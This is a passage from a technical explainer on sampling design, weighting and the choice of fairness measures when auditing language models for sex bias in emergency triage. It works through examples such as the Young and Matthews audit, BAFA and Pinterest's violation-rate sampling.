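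Gemini's result at level 1, by contrast, would be borderline in a representative sample. Such a sample would have contained about 550 level 1 cases instead of roughly 1,570, and the 75 flips against the female version and 37 against the male would have shrunk to about 26 and 13. With those counts, the *p-value*, the probability that an unbiased model would produce a split at least this uneven, is 0.037 for the large-sample version of McNemar's test and 0.053 for the exact version, so only the first is significant at the 5% level. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact version has considerably less power, which is a reason to prefer the large-sample version, but an auditor should not rest a claim of bias on that choice. Even if Gemini's true ratio at level 1 is 2, a representative sample of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting it.

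The case for oversampling is strongest at level 5. A representative sample would include about 19 level 5 patients and perhaps two flips, too few to show a bias in either direction. For psychiatric complaints, even the balanced sample was probably too small to confirm a ratio as low as 1.45.

Young and Matthews could have achieved much of this with a less drastic design. To detect a ratio of about 2 in every complaint and level, they could have started with a representative sample and added cases only to the categories that had too few. That would have taken about 400 more pairs at level 1, 570 at level 5 and 140 for respiratory and other pain complaints, or roughly 1,100 in total. The common categories would have kept nearly all their cases.

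### What balancing costs

When the sample size is fixed, each additional case an auditor draws from a rare stratum leaves one fewer for the common ones. In the 1,000-pair example, equal allocation more than doubles the variance of the estimated hospital-wide flip rate compared with proportional allocation.

Balancing also makes small biases in common complaints harder to find. General medical complaints would supply about 3,800 pairs in a representative triage sample but about 1,170 in a perfectly balanced one. At a flip rate of 12%, balancing raises the smallest F/M ratio the audit could reliably detect for these patients from about 1.3 to about 1.6. These complaints account for two-fifths of the hospital's visits, so a modest bias in them could affect more people than a severe one in a rare category.

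Testing many strata also makes false positives more likely. The triage audit has 65 ratios, one for each of the eight complaints and five levels in each of the five models. If no model were biased, about three of these ratios would still appear significant at the 5% level. A common remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Young and Matthews applied it to their 20 comparisons between models, but not to the ratios within complaints and levels.

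Correcting for all 65 ratios lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0008. DeepSeek's chest-pain result easily passes, and so does Gemini's 75 against 37, with a p-value below 0.0005. The scaled-down 26 against 13 would clearly fail. The stricter threshold also raises the number of flips needed to detect a ratio of 2 from 71 to about 160. The audit is even less able to detect differences for combinations of complaint and level. If the sample were spread evenly over all 40 combinations, each would have about 234 pairs and 28 flips, too few to detect a ratio of 2 reliably even without the correction.

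Biswas and colleagues propose that several auditors query the same model and exchange summary statistics, since one auditor may struggle to afford enough queries for every group.

### Choosing the next case from earlier answers

In all the designs so far, the auditor fixes the sample before seeing any answers. In *adaptive sampling*, the auditor uses earlier answers to choose the next cases. *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies this to Neyman allocation by estimating each stratum's variability during the audit and updating the allocation accordingly, so the auditor does not need to know the variability beforehand. The method is still designed to estimate the population average, so it does not favor strata just for being rare.

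Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed an adaptive method called BAFA for measuring a gap in accuracy between two groups. Their measure is the AUC, which for a toxicity detector is the probability that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. BAFA works in rounds:

1. The auditor queries the model on a small initial sample.
2. The auditor trains two small language models to reproduce the answers received so far. One makes the AUC gap between the groups as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between their two values.
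3. The auditor queries the 16 texts on which the two small models disagree most, then repeats the training.

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a hate-speech classifier they had deliberately biased and on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to identify professors from short biographies. The table shows the average number of queries needed to bring the mean error below 0.02. One version of BAFA chooses texts only by disagreement, while the other also explores unfamiliar texts.

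| Method | Hate-speech classifier | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 1,748 |
| Stratified sampling with BAFA's estimation method | 457 | 512 |
| BAFA, disagreement only | 144 | 340 |
| BAFA, with exploration | 256 | 356 |

Most of BAFA's reduction in queries comes from how it estimates the gap, not from how it chooses texts. On the hate-speech classifier, the estimation method alone reduced queries from 5,956 to 457, and adaptive selection reduced them further to 144. BAFA's advantage over stratified sampling was also much smaller when the auditor needed less precision. For an error below 0.05 on GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA needed 148 to 180 queries, compared with 212 for stratified sampling.

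BAFA estimates the gap over a fixed pool of about 50,000 texts, so the estimate reflects the mix of cases in that pool. The experiment compared BAFA with proportional stratified sampling, so it does not show how BAFA compares with a balanced sample for studying a rare category. An auditor who wanted to know about women with chest pain would have to run BAFA on a pool of chest-pain cases.

In practice, it is difficult to know when to stop. Hartmann and colleagues could calculate the error because they already knew the true gap, but an ordinary auditor would have to rely on the interval between the two small models. That interval contained the true gap at least 95% of the time on the hate-speech classifier but only about a third of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, although it missed by just 0.01 on average.

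## Weighting a stratified sample back to a population

The weighted average in the toy example with chest pain used only two strata, but the same method works for any number.

### Multiplying each rate by its share

The auditor calculates the rate within each stratum, multiplies it by the stratum's population share and adds up the results:

population rate = Σ W_h × r_h

W_h is stratum h's share of the population, and r_h is the rate among the cases sampled from it. The formula does not include the number of cases sampled from each stratum, so oversampling a stratum does not increase its influence on the estimate.

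The table applies this to 200 counterfactual pairs from each urgency level, with the same invented flip rates as in the allocation example.

| Level | Share of hospital visits | Flip rate | Share × flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI 1 | 5.9% | 7% | 0.41% |
| ESI 2 | 33.5% | 10% | 3.35% |
| ESI 3 | 53.6% | 15% | 8.04% |
| ESI 4 | 6.8% | 15% | 1.02% |
| ESI 5 | 0.2% | 10% | 0.02% |
| All visits | 100% | | 12.8% |

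The unweighted flip rate in this sample is 11.4%. The weighted rate is higher because level 3, where the model flips often, makes up more than half of visits but only a fifth of the sample.

If the auditor draws cases at random within each stratum, the weighted estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would equal the population rate on average over repeated samples. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, checked this by simulating thousands of audits of GPT-5.5 on a multiple-choice benchmark where they already knew its accuracy, 80.54%. They stratified the answers by the model's stated confidence. The estimates centered on the true accuracy whether the simulated auditor sampled the strata equally or in proportion to their size. Many of the models they studied were badly overconfident, but this does not bias the estimates, because the method uses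 stated confidence only to sort answers into strata.

### Giving each case a weight

The auditor can get the same result by attaching a weight to each case. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed dividing each sampled value by the case's probability of selection:

estimated population total = Σ y_i / π_i

Here y_i is the result for case i, such as 1 for a flip and 0 for no flip, and π_i is the probability that the sample includes that case. A case with a 1 in 50 chance of selection therefore counts as 50 cases. Dividing the total by the size of the population gives the rate. In a stratified sample, a case's probability of selection is the number of cases sampled from its stratum divided by the number in the stratum. The formula then gives the same answer as weighting each stratum's rate by its share of the population.

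In the triage audit, level 1 accounts for 5.9% of the 407,428 eligible visits (about 24,000) and 16.8% of the sample (about 1,570 cases). Each sampled level 1 case therefore represents about 15 visits, compared with about 43 for the average sampled case. Relative to that average, a level 1 case has a weight of 5.9 / 16.8, or about 0.35. The other four levels together have an average weight of 1.13.

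### What weighting costs in precision

The variance of the weighted rate is

variance = Σ W_h² × S_h² / n_h

where n_h is the number of cases sampled from stratum h and S_h² is the variance among its cases, which for a flip rate r is about r(1 − r). If the auditor samples a large fraction of a stratum, its term shrinks by a factor of 1 − n_h / N_h, where N_h is the number of cases the stratum contains.

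In the example with 1,000 pairs, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 9.8% to 15.9%. Level 3 contributes 77% of the variance because its 200 pairs determine more than half of the estimate.

Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, describe a standard way to express how much precision oversampling costs. The *design effect*, a term the statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965, is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. The *effective sample size* is the actual sample size divided by the design effect. If every stratum has the same mean and variance, the design effect depends only on the weights:

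design effect = n × Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)²

For example, suppose one region of a country has 80% of the population and another has 20%, and a survey interviews 1,000 people in each. The design effect for a national average is 1.36, so the 2,000 interviews give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,471.

If the triage audit had sampled the five urgency levels equally, its design effect would be

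5 × (0.059² + 0.335² + 0.536² + 0.068² + 0.002²) ≈ 2.04

so its 9,346 pairs would be worth about 4,600 for estimating a hospital-wide average. This figure is only illustrative, because the audit's full allocation is unknown and the roughly 800 eligible level 5 visits were too few for equal sampling. The table compares several possible allocations.

| Assumed sample of 9,346 pairs | Design effect | Effective number of pairs |
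|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the hospital | 1.00 | 9,346 |
| 16.8% at level 1, about 800 pairs at level 5, the rest split equally | 1.65 | 5,700 |
| Equal numbers at each level | 2.04 | 4,600 |
| Equal numbers in all 40 combinations of level and complaint | 3.6 | 2,600 |

The second and third rows ignore the balancing by complaint. The last row accounts for it, but assumes that every complaint has the same mix of urgency levels at the hospital. Even 2,600 effective pairs would be more than enough to detect a net difference as large as DeepSeek's 4.4 points, which requires about 490 pairs, but too few to reliably detect Gemini's 1.7 points, which requires about 3,100.

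Kish's formula is a planning tool and can give a misleading design effect when strata differ in variance. With the invented flip rates above, the true design effect is 2.12, close to the formula's 2.04. But Kalton and colleagues also describe a survey of the same two regions in which 5% of people in the large region and 50% in the small one have some characteristic. The formula still gives 1.36, while the true design effect is 0.67. Oversampling the small region improves precision because the characteristic varies much more there.

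Choi and colleagues found that, with 200 human-checked answers, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when they sampled the strata equally and 2.46 points when they sampled in proportion. An auditor using equal allocation would need roughly 3.4 times as many checked answers to get the same precision.

An auditor can recover some precision by predicting the result for every case in the frame, including those the audit never tests. The *difference estimator* averages these predictions, then uses the weighted sample to correct their average error. Fogliato and colleagues recommend it when the predictions are accurate.

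### Why the weights need all 40 shares

The audit sampled by combination of urgency level and complaint, such as chest pain at level 2. Young and Matthews report how common each level and each complaint is, but not how common each combination is.

The separate shares do not determine the share of visits in each combination. Chest pain accounts for 8.0% of visits and level 2 for 33.5%. If the two were unrelated, chest pain at level 2 would make up 8.0% × 33.5%, or 2.7%, of visits. But the published figures are compatible with any share from zero, if no chest-pain patient is at level 2, to 8.0%, if all of them are.

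Suppose a model disadvantages women by 20 percentage points in chest-pain cases at urgency level 2 and treats the sexes equally everywhere else. The hospital-wide gap is 0.5 points if these cases make up 2.7% of visits and 1.2 points if they make up 6%. Multiplying a weight for urgency by a weight for complaint would not establish the correct share, because it assumes that urgency and complaint are unrelated.

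The separate shares are enough if the effects of urgency and complaint are *additive*, meaning that each complaint raises or lowers the rate by the same amount at every urgency level. The rate for level j and complaint k can then be written as a + b_j + c_k, and the population average becomes

a + Σ W_j × b_j + Σ W_k × c_k

which contains only the separate shares. The auditor can estimate a, b and c by fitting this model to the sample. But the auditor needs results for the individual combinations to check whether the effects really are additive, and in a model that handles women's chest pain badly only when the case looks borderline, they would not be.

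Anyone with access to the Boston database could count the 40 shares directly, so there is little reason to rely on this assumption for that hospital.

### Reweighting the F/M ratio

To weight a ratio, the auditor weights the numerator and the denominator separately, then divides:

weighted F/M ratio = Σ W_h × f_h / Σ W_h × m_h

Here f_h is the share of pairs in stratum h in which the female version gets the less urgent level, and m_h is the share in which the male version does.

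Averaging the ratios gives the wrong answer. DeepSeek's ratio was 9.1 for chest pain and about 1.95 for all other complaints combined. Weighting those ratios by 8% and 92% gives 2.52, which is higher than the audit's overall 2.15 even though chest pain is rarer at the hospital than in a balanced sample. The correct calculation gives 2.07, assuming chest pain supplied an eighth of the pairs. Averaging the ratios exaggerates chest pain's contribution because its ratio is high mainly due to few flips against men rather than unusually many against women.

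Young and Matthews publish enough data for one partial correction by urgency that requires no guess about the sample. They report Gemini's level 1 flips in each direction, and level 1's share of both the sample and hospital visits. Weighting level 1 to its share of hospital visits lowers Gemini's F/M ratio from 1.34 to about 1.30 and raises its flip rate from 11.7% to about 12.4%. This correction does not change the sample's mix of levels 2 to 5 or the mix of complaints within each level.

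Correcting by complaint could matter more, because general medical complaints are much more common at the hospital than in a balanced sample. The table gives the weight each complaint would have if the sample were perfectly balanced, and the DeepSeek ratios that Young and Matthews state in their text.

| Complaint | Weight | DeepSeek F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|
| General medical | 3.25 | Not stated |
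| Abdominal pain | 1.10 | 2.41 |
| Trauma | 0.86 | Not stated |
| Neurological | 0.72 | 3.88 |
| Chest pain | 0.64 | 9.10 |
| Psychiatric | 0.54 | 1.45 |
| Respiratory | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Other pain | 0.39 | 2.30 |

We can roughly estimate the weighted ratio by assuming that DeepSeek flipped equally often for every complaint except chest pain. Subtracting the six known complaints from the overall counts leaves about 170 flips against the female version and 121 against the male for general medical and trauma cases, a combined ratio of about 1.4. With the weights in the table, DeepSeek's overall ratio falls from 2.15 to about 1.9. It could range from 1.7 to 2.1 if the ratio for general medical complaints is between 1 and 2. On these assumptions, DeepSeek would still disadvantage women among the hospital's patients, but somewhat less than the unweighted ratio suggests.

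This estimate ignores urgency. A full correction requires the number of pairs and the flips in each direction for all 40 combinations, which Young and Matthews do not publish. Their charts show how often each model flipped in each direction for each complaint, so the data behind those charts would at least replace the guesses about complaints. The charts for urgency level show only the ratios, which are not enough to calculate a weighted ratio.

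The auditor would also have to compute the confidence interval differently. Each resample would redraw pairs within each stratum, rather than from the whole sample, and the auditor would recalculate the weighted ratio each time.

### When weighting fails

Weighting cannot supply results for a stratum with no cases. The method for estimating deployment scores in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) therefore requires the test data to cover every kind of case that occurs in deployment. An auditor can merge an empty stratum with a similar one, but only by assuming that the model behaves the same way on both. The size of the missing stratum limits the possible error. If it makes up 1% of the population, it can contribute at most 1 percentage point to the overall flip rate.

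A stratum can also have too few cases for its weight. If urgency and complaint were unrelated at the Boston hospital, general medical cases at level 3 would make up about 22% of visits. In a perfectly balanced sample they would supply only 2.5% of the pairs, about 234, each with a weight of nearly 9. A few unusual answers among those pairs could shift the hospital-wide estimate. Kalton and colleagues suggest merging strata or *trimming* (capping) extremely large weights. Trimming makes the estimate more stable but can bias it, because the trimmed cases no longer count for their full share.

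The choice of strata matters most when the auditor applies the results to a different population. Within the original frame, random selection tends to keep the sample representative on characteristics that the auditor did not stratify by. For example, the level 3 chest-pain cases in the triage sample should have roughly the same age distribution as all such patients in the Boston records. Another hospital might have the same mix of urgency and complaints but older patients, and weights based only on urgency and complaint would not adjust for the difference in age.

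Gemini's flip rates and F/M ratios imply a net disadvantage of 0.6 points for the male version among patients aged 18 to 44, but a net disadvantage for women of 2.6 points among those aged 45 to 64 and 3.9 points among those 65 and over. If these rates held elsewhere, the overall disadvantage for women would be about 1.2 points at a hospital where half the patients were under 45 and a fifth were 65 or over, and about 2.6 points at one where those proportions were reversed.

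Models may also respond to details that an auditor would not think to stratify by. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two discharged patients to call first. Changing one patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid shifted the probability that the model chose that patient by 40.3 percentage points. Under the scoring rule they set for the task, the shift should have been only 10.4 points. An audit weighted by urgency and complaint could therefore give the wrong answer for a hospital whose mix of insurers differs from the sample's.

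Out-of-date shares cause a similar error. In the toy example with a 10-point chest-pain gap, the population gap rises from 0.8 to 1.2 points when chest pain goes from 8% to 12% of visits. An auditor still using the old share would report 0.8, and the confidence interval would not account for the error because the usual variance formula treats the shares as exact.

### Post-stratification when nobody controlled the selection

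All the calculations so far require known selection probabilities. These are often unknown, for instance when staff volunteer cases or an auditor uses whatever records a company provides.

Without random selection or some other assumption, we can infer very little about the untested cases from the tested ones. Choi and colleagues calculate the limits by allowing each unchecked case to have either result. In the triage audit, DeepSeek had about 1,120 flips in 9,346 pairs. By this method, its flip rate across all 407,428 visits could be anywhere from 0.3% to 98%.

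*Post-stratification* is the usual repair. After collecting the sample, the auditor sorts it into groups whose population shares are known and gives each case in group h the weight that Little (1993), in *Post-Stratification*, describes:

w_h = r × P_h / r_h

where r is the total number of cases, P_h is the group's share of the population and r_h is the number of cases in the group. Suppose hospital staff volunteer 300 cases, of which 150 involve chest pain. At a hospital where chest pain accounts for 8% of visits, each chest-pain case gets a weight of 300 × 0.08 / 150, or 0.16, and each other case gets 1.84.

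This corrects the share of chest-pain cases in the sample, but not how those cases were chosen. If staff volunteered the chest-pain cases they found most troubling, the chest-pain cases in the weighted sample would still be the troubling ones. Post-stratification works to the extent that, within each group, the cases in the sample resemble those outside it. The auditor has to argue for that assumption, which random selection would have made unnecessary.

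Post-stratification can also improve a random sample. If the triage sample happened to include too many older patients, the auditor could reweight it to match the hospital's age distribution.

### Oversampling risky content at Pinterest

The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run for more than a year. The system solves the same sampling problem as in a fairness audit, because violations are rare and the company wants a rate for all views.

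The system works in four steps:

1. Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score. Items without a score get a typical one, so that new content can still enter the sample.
2. The system draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by its risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero.
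3. A language model checks each sampled item against the written policy.
4. The system divides each item's views by its selection probability. It adds up the results for the violating items and divides by the total for all sampled items.

Suppose two posts have the same number of views but one has ten times the risk score. The system is ten times as likely to draw the higher-scoring post but gives it a tenth of the weight in the estimate, which cancels out the oversampling. The score determines which items the system checks most often, but not whether they count as violations.

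Dobi and colleagues compared this method with sampling by views alone. For the same number of labels, the share of violating items in this method's sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high in three policy areas. The system labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each area, enough to detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate. The same sample also provides separate rates for each country or part of the site.

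Pinterest keeps its violation rates secret, so the evidence for the estimates' accuracy comes from a simulation with 300,000 artificial items and a known violation rate of about 0.5%. With 10,000 labels, using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by 46%, even though the effective sample size by Kish's formula was only 43% of the number of labels. Kish's formula includes the precision lost to unequal weights but not the precision gained by finding more violations.

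The simulation also shows that too much oversampling makes estimates less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power, about 20% of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated each estimate. They advise using the mildest oversampling that finds enough violations.

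A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When the simulated scores were much worse at identifying violations, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, while the interval widened by 63%. A fairness auditor could use the same design by replacing the risk score with a low-compute prediction of which counterfactual pairs will flip.

The weights do not correct labeling errors, which matter most when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the language model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the violations it reports are false. Pinterest therefore sends a random part of the sample to human reviewers to estimate the error rates. With a false positive rate f and a share r of real violations detected, the corrected rate is

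true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies this formula only when the estimated errors are large enough to matter.

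## Which fairness measures change with the mix of cases

An auditor needs to weight only the measures that change with the mix of cases. How the auditor selected the cases determines which measures these are. The simplest design to analyze selects cases by reference label alone.

### Selecting cases by their reference label

Suppose a hospital sees 2,000 women and 2,000 men, and nurses label 10% of the women and 30% of the men urgent. A model rates as urgent 70% of the urgent women, 80% of the urgent men and 10% of the non-urgent patients of each sex. The auditor tests the model on every urgent case and a random quarter of the non-urgent cases, which makes 800 urgent and 800 non-urgent cases.

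| Label and model's rating | Women, hospital | Women, sample | Men, hospital | Men, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, rated urgent (TP) | 140 | 140 | 480 | 480 |
| Urgent, rated non-urgent (FN) | 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Non-urgent, rated urgent (FP) | 180 | 45 | 140 | 35 |
| Non-urgent, rated non-urgent (TN) | 1,620 | 405 | 1,260 | 315 |

The *positive predictive value* is the share of urgent ratings that match the label. *Kappa* measures agreement with the nurses beyond what chance would produce. The *odds ratio* here is (TP × TN) / (FP × FN).

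| Measure | Women, hospital | Men, hospital | Women, sample | Men, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Odds ratio, rating and label | 21 | 36 | 21 | 36 |
| Share rated urgent | 16.0% | 31.0% | 28.5% | 54.2% |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 87.0% | 83.8% | 83.7% |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Positive predictive value | 43.8% | 77.4% | 75.7% | 93.2% |

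The first three measures stay the same because the sampling fractions cancel. If the auditor keeps a fraction s of urgent cases and t of non-urgent ones, then

true positive rate = s·TP / (s·TP + s·FN) = TP / (TP + FN)

odds ratio = (s·TP × t·TN) / (t·FP × s·FN) = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

The false positive rate works the same way with t. The other measures combine urgent and non-urgent cases, so they depend on P, the share of cases labeled urgent:

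share rated urgent = P × TPR + (1 − P) × FPR

accuracy = P × TPR + (1 − P) × (1 − FPR)

The same model therefore has a demographic parity difference of 15 points at the hospital and almost 26 in the sample. Kappa changes because accuracy changes and because the agreement expected by chance depends on how common each label and rating is.

The positive predictive value changes more consistently. The odds that an urgent rating is correct become four times as high for both sexes, going from 140:180 to 140:45 among women. The sex with the higher value therefore still has the higher value, and two equal values would remain equal, but the size of the gap changes. The same applies to calibration at each level of a scale when the label is the outcome. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) similarly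 reports that certain models trained on data selected by outcome are miscalibrated to the same extent in every group.

This assumes that the auditor selects cases without regard to sex. If the auditor instead took equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent cases within each sex, the model would rate 40% of women and 45% of men urgent. The gap would shrink to 5 points because this sampling design removes the difference in how often nurses label women and men urgent.

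### The same model on two samples of emergency patients

Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, tested models on both kinds of sample. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo doctors' notes from a San Francisco emergency department and asked whether each patient needed admission, a scan or X-ray, or antibiotics. The reference label was what actually happened. For each question they drew 10,000 visits with equal numbers of yes and no labels, and another 1,000 with the hospital's usual mix. The table gives GPT-4-turbo's results on admission for one of their four prompts. The last five measures were calculated from the published counts.

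| Measure | Balanced sample | Hospital mix |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted | 50% | 23.8% |
| True positive rate | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| False positive rate | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| Odds ratio | 31 | 32 |
| Share recommended for admission | 78.1% | 64.9% |
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 57.7% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Positive predictive value | 62.6% | 35.7% |

The results follow the algebra closely, although the second odds ratio is imprecise because the model missed only six admissions in the smaller sample.

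A resident physician who read both kinds of sample had different error rates on each. On the balanced sample, the physician wrongly recommended admission for 26% of patients who went home and caught 73% of true admissions. With the usual mix, where admissions were rarer, these rates fell to 10% and 63%. For scans, which were more common in the usual mix, both rates rose. The physician may have adjusted to how often the answer seemed to be yes, which a language model that receives each case separately cannot do. An audit that compares a model with human readers on a balanced sample may therefore misjudge how the humans perform at work.

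### Odds ratios and case-control studies

Epidemiologists have long used the odds ratio because this kind of sampling does not change it. In a *case-control study*, they recruit people with a disease and a comparison group without it, then ask how many in each group had some exposure, such as a drug or a genetic trait. This takes far fewer people than following a whole population until enough people fall ill.

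Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, give the example of a trait found in 20% of people that raises the risk of a disease from 1% to 2.5%. Among 100,000 people, 500 of the 20,000 with the trait would fall ill, as would 800 of the 80,000 without it. The true risk ratio is 2.5 and the odds ratio is 2.54. If a researcher studies all 1,300 patients and 1,300 healthy people, about 257 of the healthy people will have the trait. In this sample, 66% of people with the trait are ill, compared with 43% of those without it, which gives a misleading risk ratio of 1.5. The odds ratio is still 2.54, because sampling multiplies the odds of disease by the same constant in both groups, as *Excess Relative Risk as an Effect Measure in Case-Control Studies* explains.

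This works only if the researcher selects the healthy people without regard to exposure. Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023) state this condition in their derivation in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*. Case-control studies also cannot estimate predictive values directly. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) note this limitation in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, where they describe their own study of hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss was so rare that they felt they had to use a case-control design.

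The analogy with a fairness audit is imperfect because epidemiologists select people by the outcome they are studying, while a triage auditor selects cases by the nurse's label to study the model's rating. In the example above, the odds of an urgent rating are 2.36 times as high for men as for women at the hospital and 2.98 times as high in the sample. Sampling by label can change this odds ratio because the ratio relates sex to the model's rating, and the label is neither of these. The auditor can instead calculate the odds ratio separately for each label. Among patients labeled urgent, it is 1.71 in both the hospital and the sample.

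Odds ratios are also easy to misread when the outcome is common. If a model rates 60% of men and 50% of women as urgent, the risk ratio is 1.2 but the odds ratio is 1.5. *Presymptomatic Risk Assessment for Chronic Non-Communicable Diseases* warns that for common diseases an odds ratio can be quite high even when the increase in risk is minor.

A further problem is that when strata are combined, the overall odds ratio can depend on the mix of cases even if the odds ratio is identical in every stratum. Kerr and colleagues call this *noncollapsibility*. Suppose a model rates 20% of women and 50% of men urgent for one complaint, and 50% and 80% for another. The odds ratio is 4 for each complaint. If each complaint makes up half the cases for both sexes, the overall shares are 35% and 65%, and the odds ratio is 3.4.

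### When true positive rates change too

The true positive rate stayed fixed in these examples because the auditor sampled by the same two categories used to calculate it. The triage audit instead sampled by five urgency levels and counted levels 1 and 2 as positive cases. Level 1 makes up 15% of positive cases at the Boston hospital and about 40% of those in the audit sample, if levels 2 to 4 each supplied about a quarter of the sample.

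The table shows the effect for a model with invented rates at each level.

| Level | Rated urgent | Share of hospital visits | Approximate share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI 1 | 98% | 5.9% | 17% |
| ESI 2 | 75% | 33.5% | 25% |
| ESI 3 | 30% | 53.6% | 25% |
| ESI 4 | 5% | 6.8% | 25% |
| ESI 5 | 5% | 0.2% | 8% |

The true positive rate is 78% at the hospital and 84% in the sample. The false positive rate is 27% at the hospital and 16% in the sample, because the audit oversamples level 4 and 5 patients, who are easy to recognize as non-urgent. The model looks better on both measures because the sample contains more obvious cases and fewer borderline ones.

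The gap between groups also changes. If the model caught the same share of women as men at level 1 but a share 7 points lower for women at level 2, the gap in true positive rates would be 6.0 points at the hospital and 4.2 in the sample. Young and Matthews set a limit of 5 points in advance for the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, though they report no results for this measure. This model could meet the limit on their sample and exceed it at the hospital.

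Balancing by complaint has a similar effect. It gives general medical complaints too little weight, so if a model often misses urgent cases among them, its true positive rate in the audit would be too high.

Medical researchers call such variation a *spectrum effect*. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define it as a difference in a test's sensitivity (the true positive rate) or specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) according to the characteristics of the patient or the disease. Case-control studies of diagnostic tests are especially prone to the problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that their patients tend to be the sickest and their controls the healthiest, which inflates both measures. It cites a review of 184 studies in which case-control designs tended to overestimate diagnostic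 performance threefold compared with designs that recruited everyone together.

The effect also appears among ordinary patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an exercise test for heart disease whose positive likelihood ratio (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate) was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure.

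Changing the sample can change both prevalence and difficulty. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* tested whether GPT-4o and a smaller model could find reports that confuse left and right. Both models did well on a balanced set that included artificial errors, but much worse on real reports, where errors were rare. Its authors also suspect that the artificial errors were more obvious than the real ones. Weighting by prevalence alone would not correct for that difference.

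### How the triage audit's accuracy would move

Gemini had the highest accuracy in the triage audit, matching the nurse's exact level in 44.3% of cases. To weight that figure to the hospital's mix of cases, an auditor needs the share Gemini matched at each level, which Young and Matthews show on the diagonal of the model's confusion matrix.

The figures in their text are enough to correct for the oversampling of level 1. Gemini gave level 1 in only 1.6% of its answers, while nurses gave it to 16.8% of the sample. Even if all of those answers were right, Gemini matched at most a tenth of level 1 cases, so its accuracy on the other levels combined must be between 51% and 53%. Reducing level 1 to its 5.9% share of hospital visits raises overall accuracy to 49% or 50%.

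This correction leaves the mix of levels 2 to 5 unchanged. Level 3 matters most for the rest of the calculation. Each 10 points of accuracy at that level add about 2.5 points to the sample figure but 5.4 to the hospital figure.

A natural mix of cases includes few rare ones. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, for example, included only two emergencies. Audits can report accuracy and the number of cases at each urgency level, so they don't have to choose between a realistic average and useful detail.

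### Thresholds chosen before the audit

Young and Matthews chose their fairness thresholds before testing any model, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. But a threshold chosen for one population may not suit a sample with a different mix of cases.

Every model stayed within the 5-point limit on demographic parity under the baseline prompt, and DeepSeek had the largest gap at 2.4 points. This measure counts only answers that cross the line between levels 2 and 3. A model will usually place a very sick patient, or one with a trivial complaint, on the same side of that line whatever the patient's sex, so most of the gap probably comes from patients whom nurses placed at levels 2 and 3. These patients make up 87% of hospital visits but only about half of the sample.

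If levels 2 and 3 each produced half of the gap, DeepSeek's gap at the hospital would be about 4.2 points. It would be about 3.2 points if level 2 produced the whole gap and about 5.1 if level 3 did. DeepSeek might therefore fail the same threshold on the hospital's patients. These figures don't account for the balancing by complaint.

Young and Matthews call a gap of 5 to 10 points concerning and one above 20 points unacceptable, but they do not classify gaps between 10 and 20.

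All five models passed the audit's calibration test, which required the largest difference in admission rates between women and men at the same model level to be below 3 points. The result depends on the mix of cases because a model can place patients from several of the nurses' levels at one of its own. For example, a model might place all patients from the nurses' levels 1 and 2 at its level 2. Suppose women and men from the nurses' level 1 are later admitted at equal rates, but the women's rate is 4 points lower among patients from the nurses' level 2. The calibration gap would be 2.4 points if the nurses' level 1 supplied 40% of these patients, as in the audit sample, and 3.4 points if it supplied 15%, as at the hospital.

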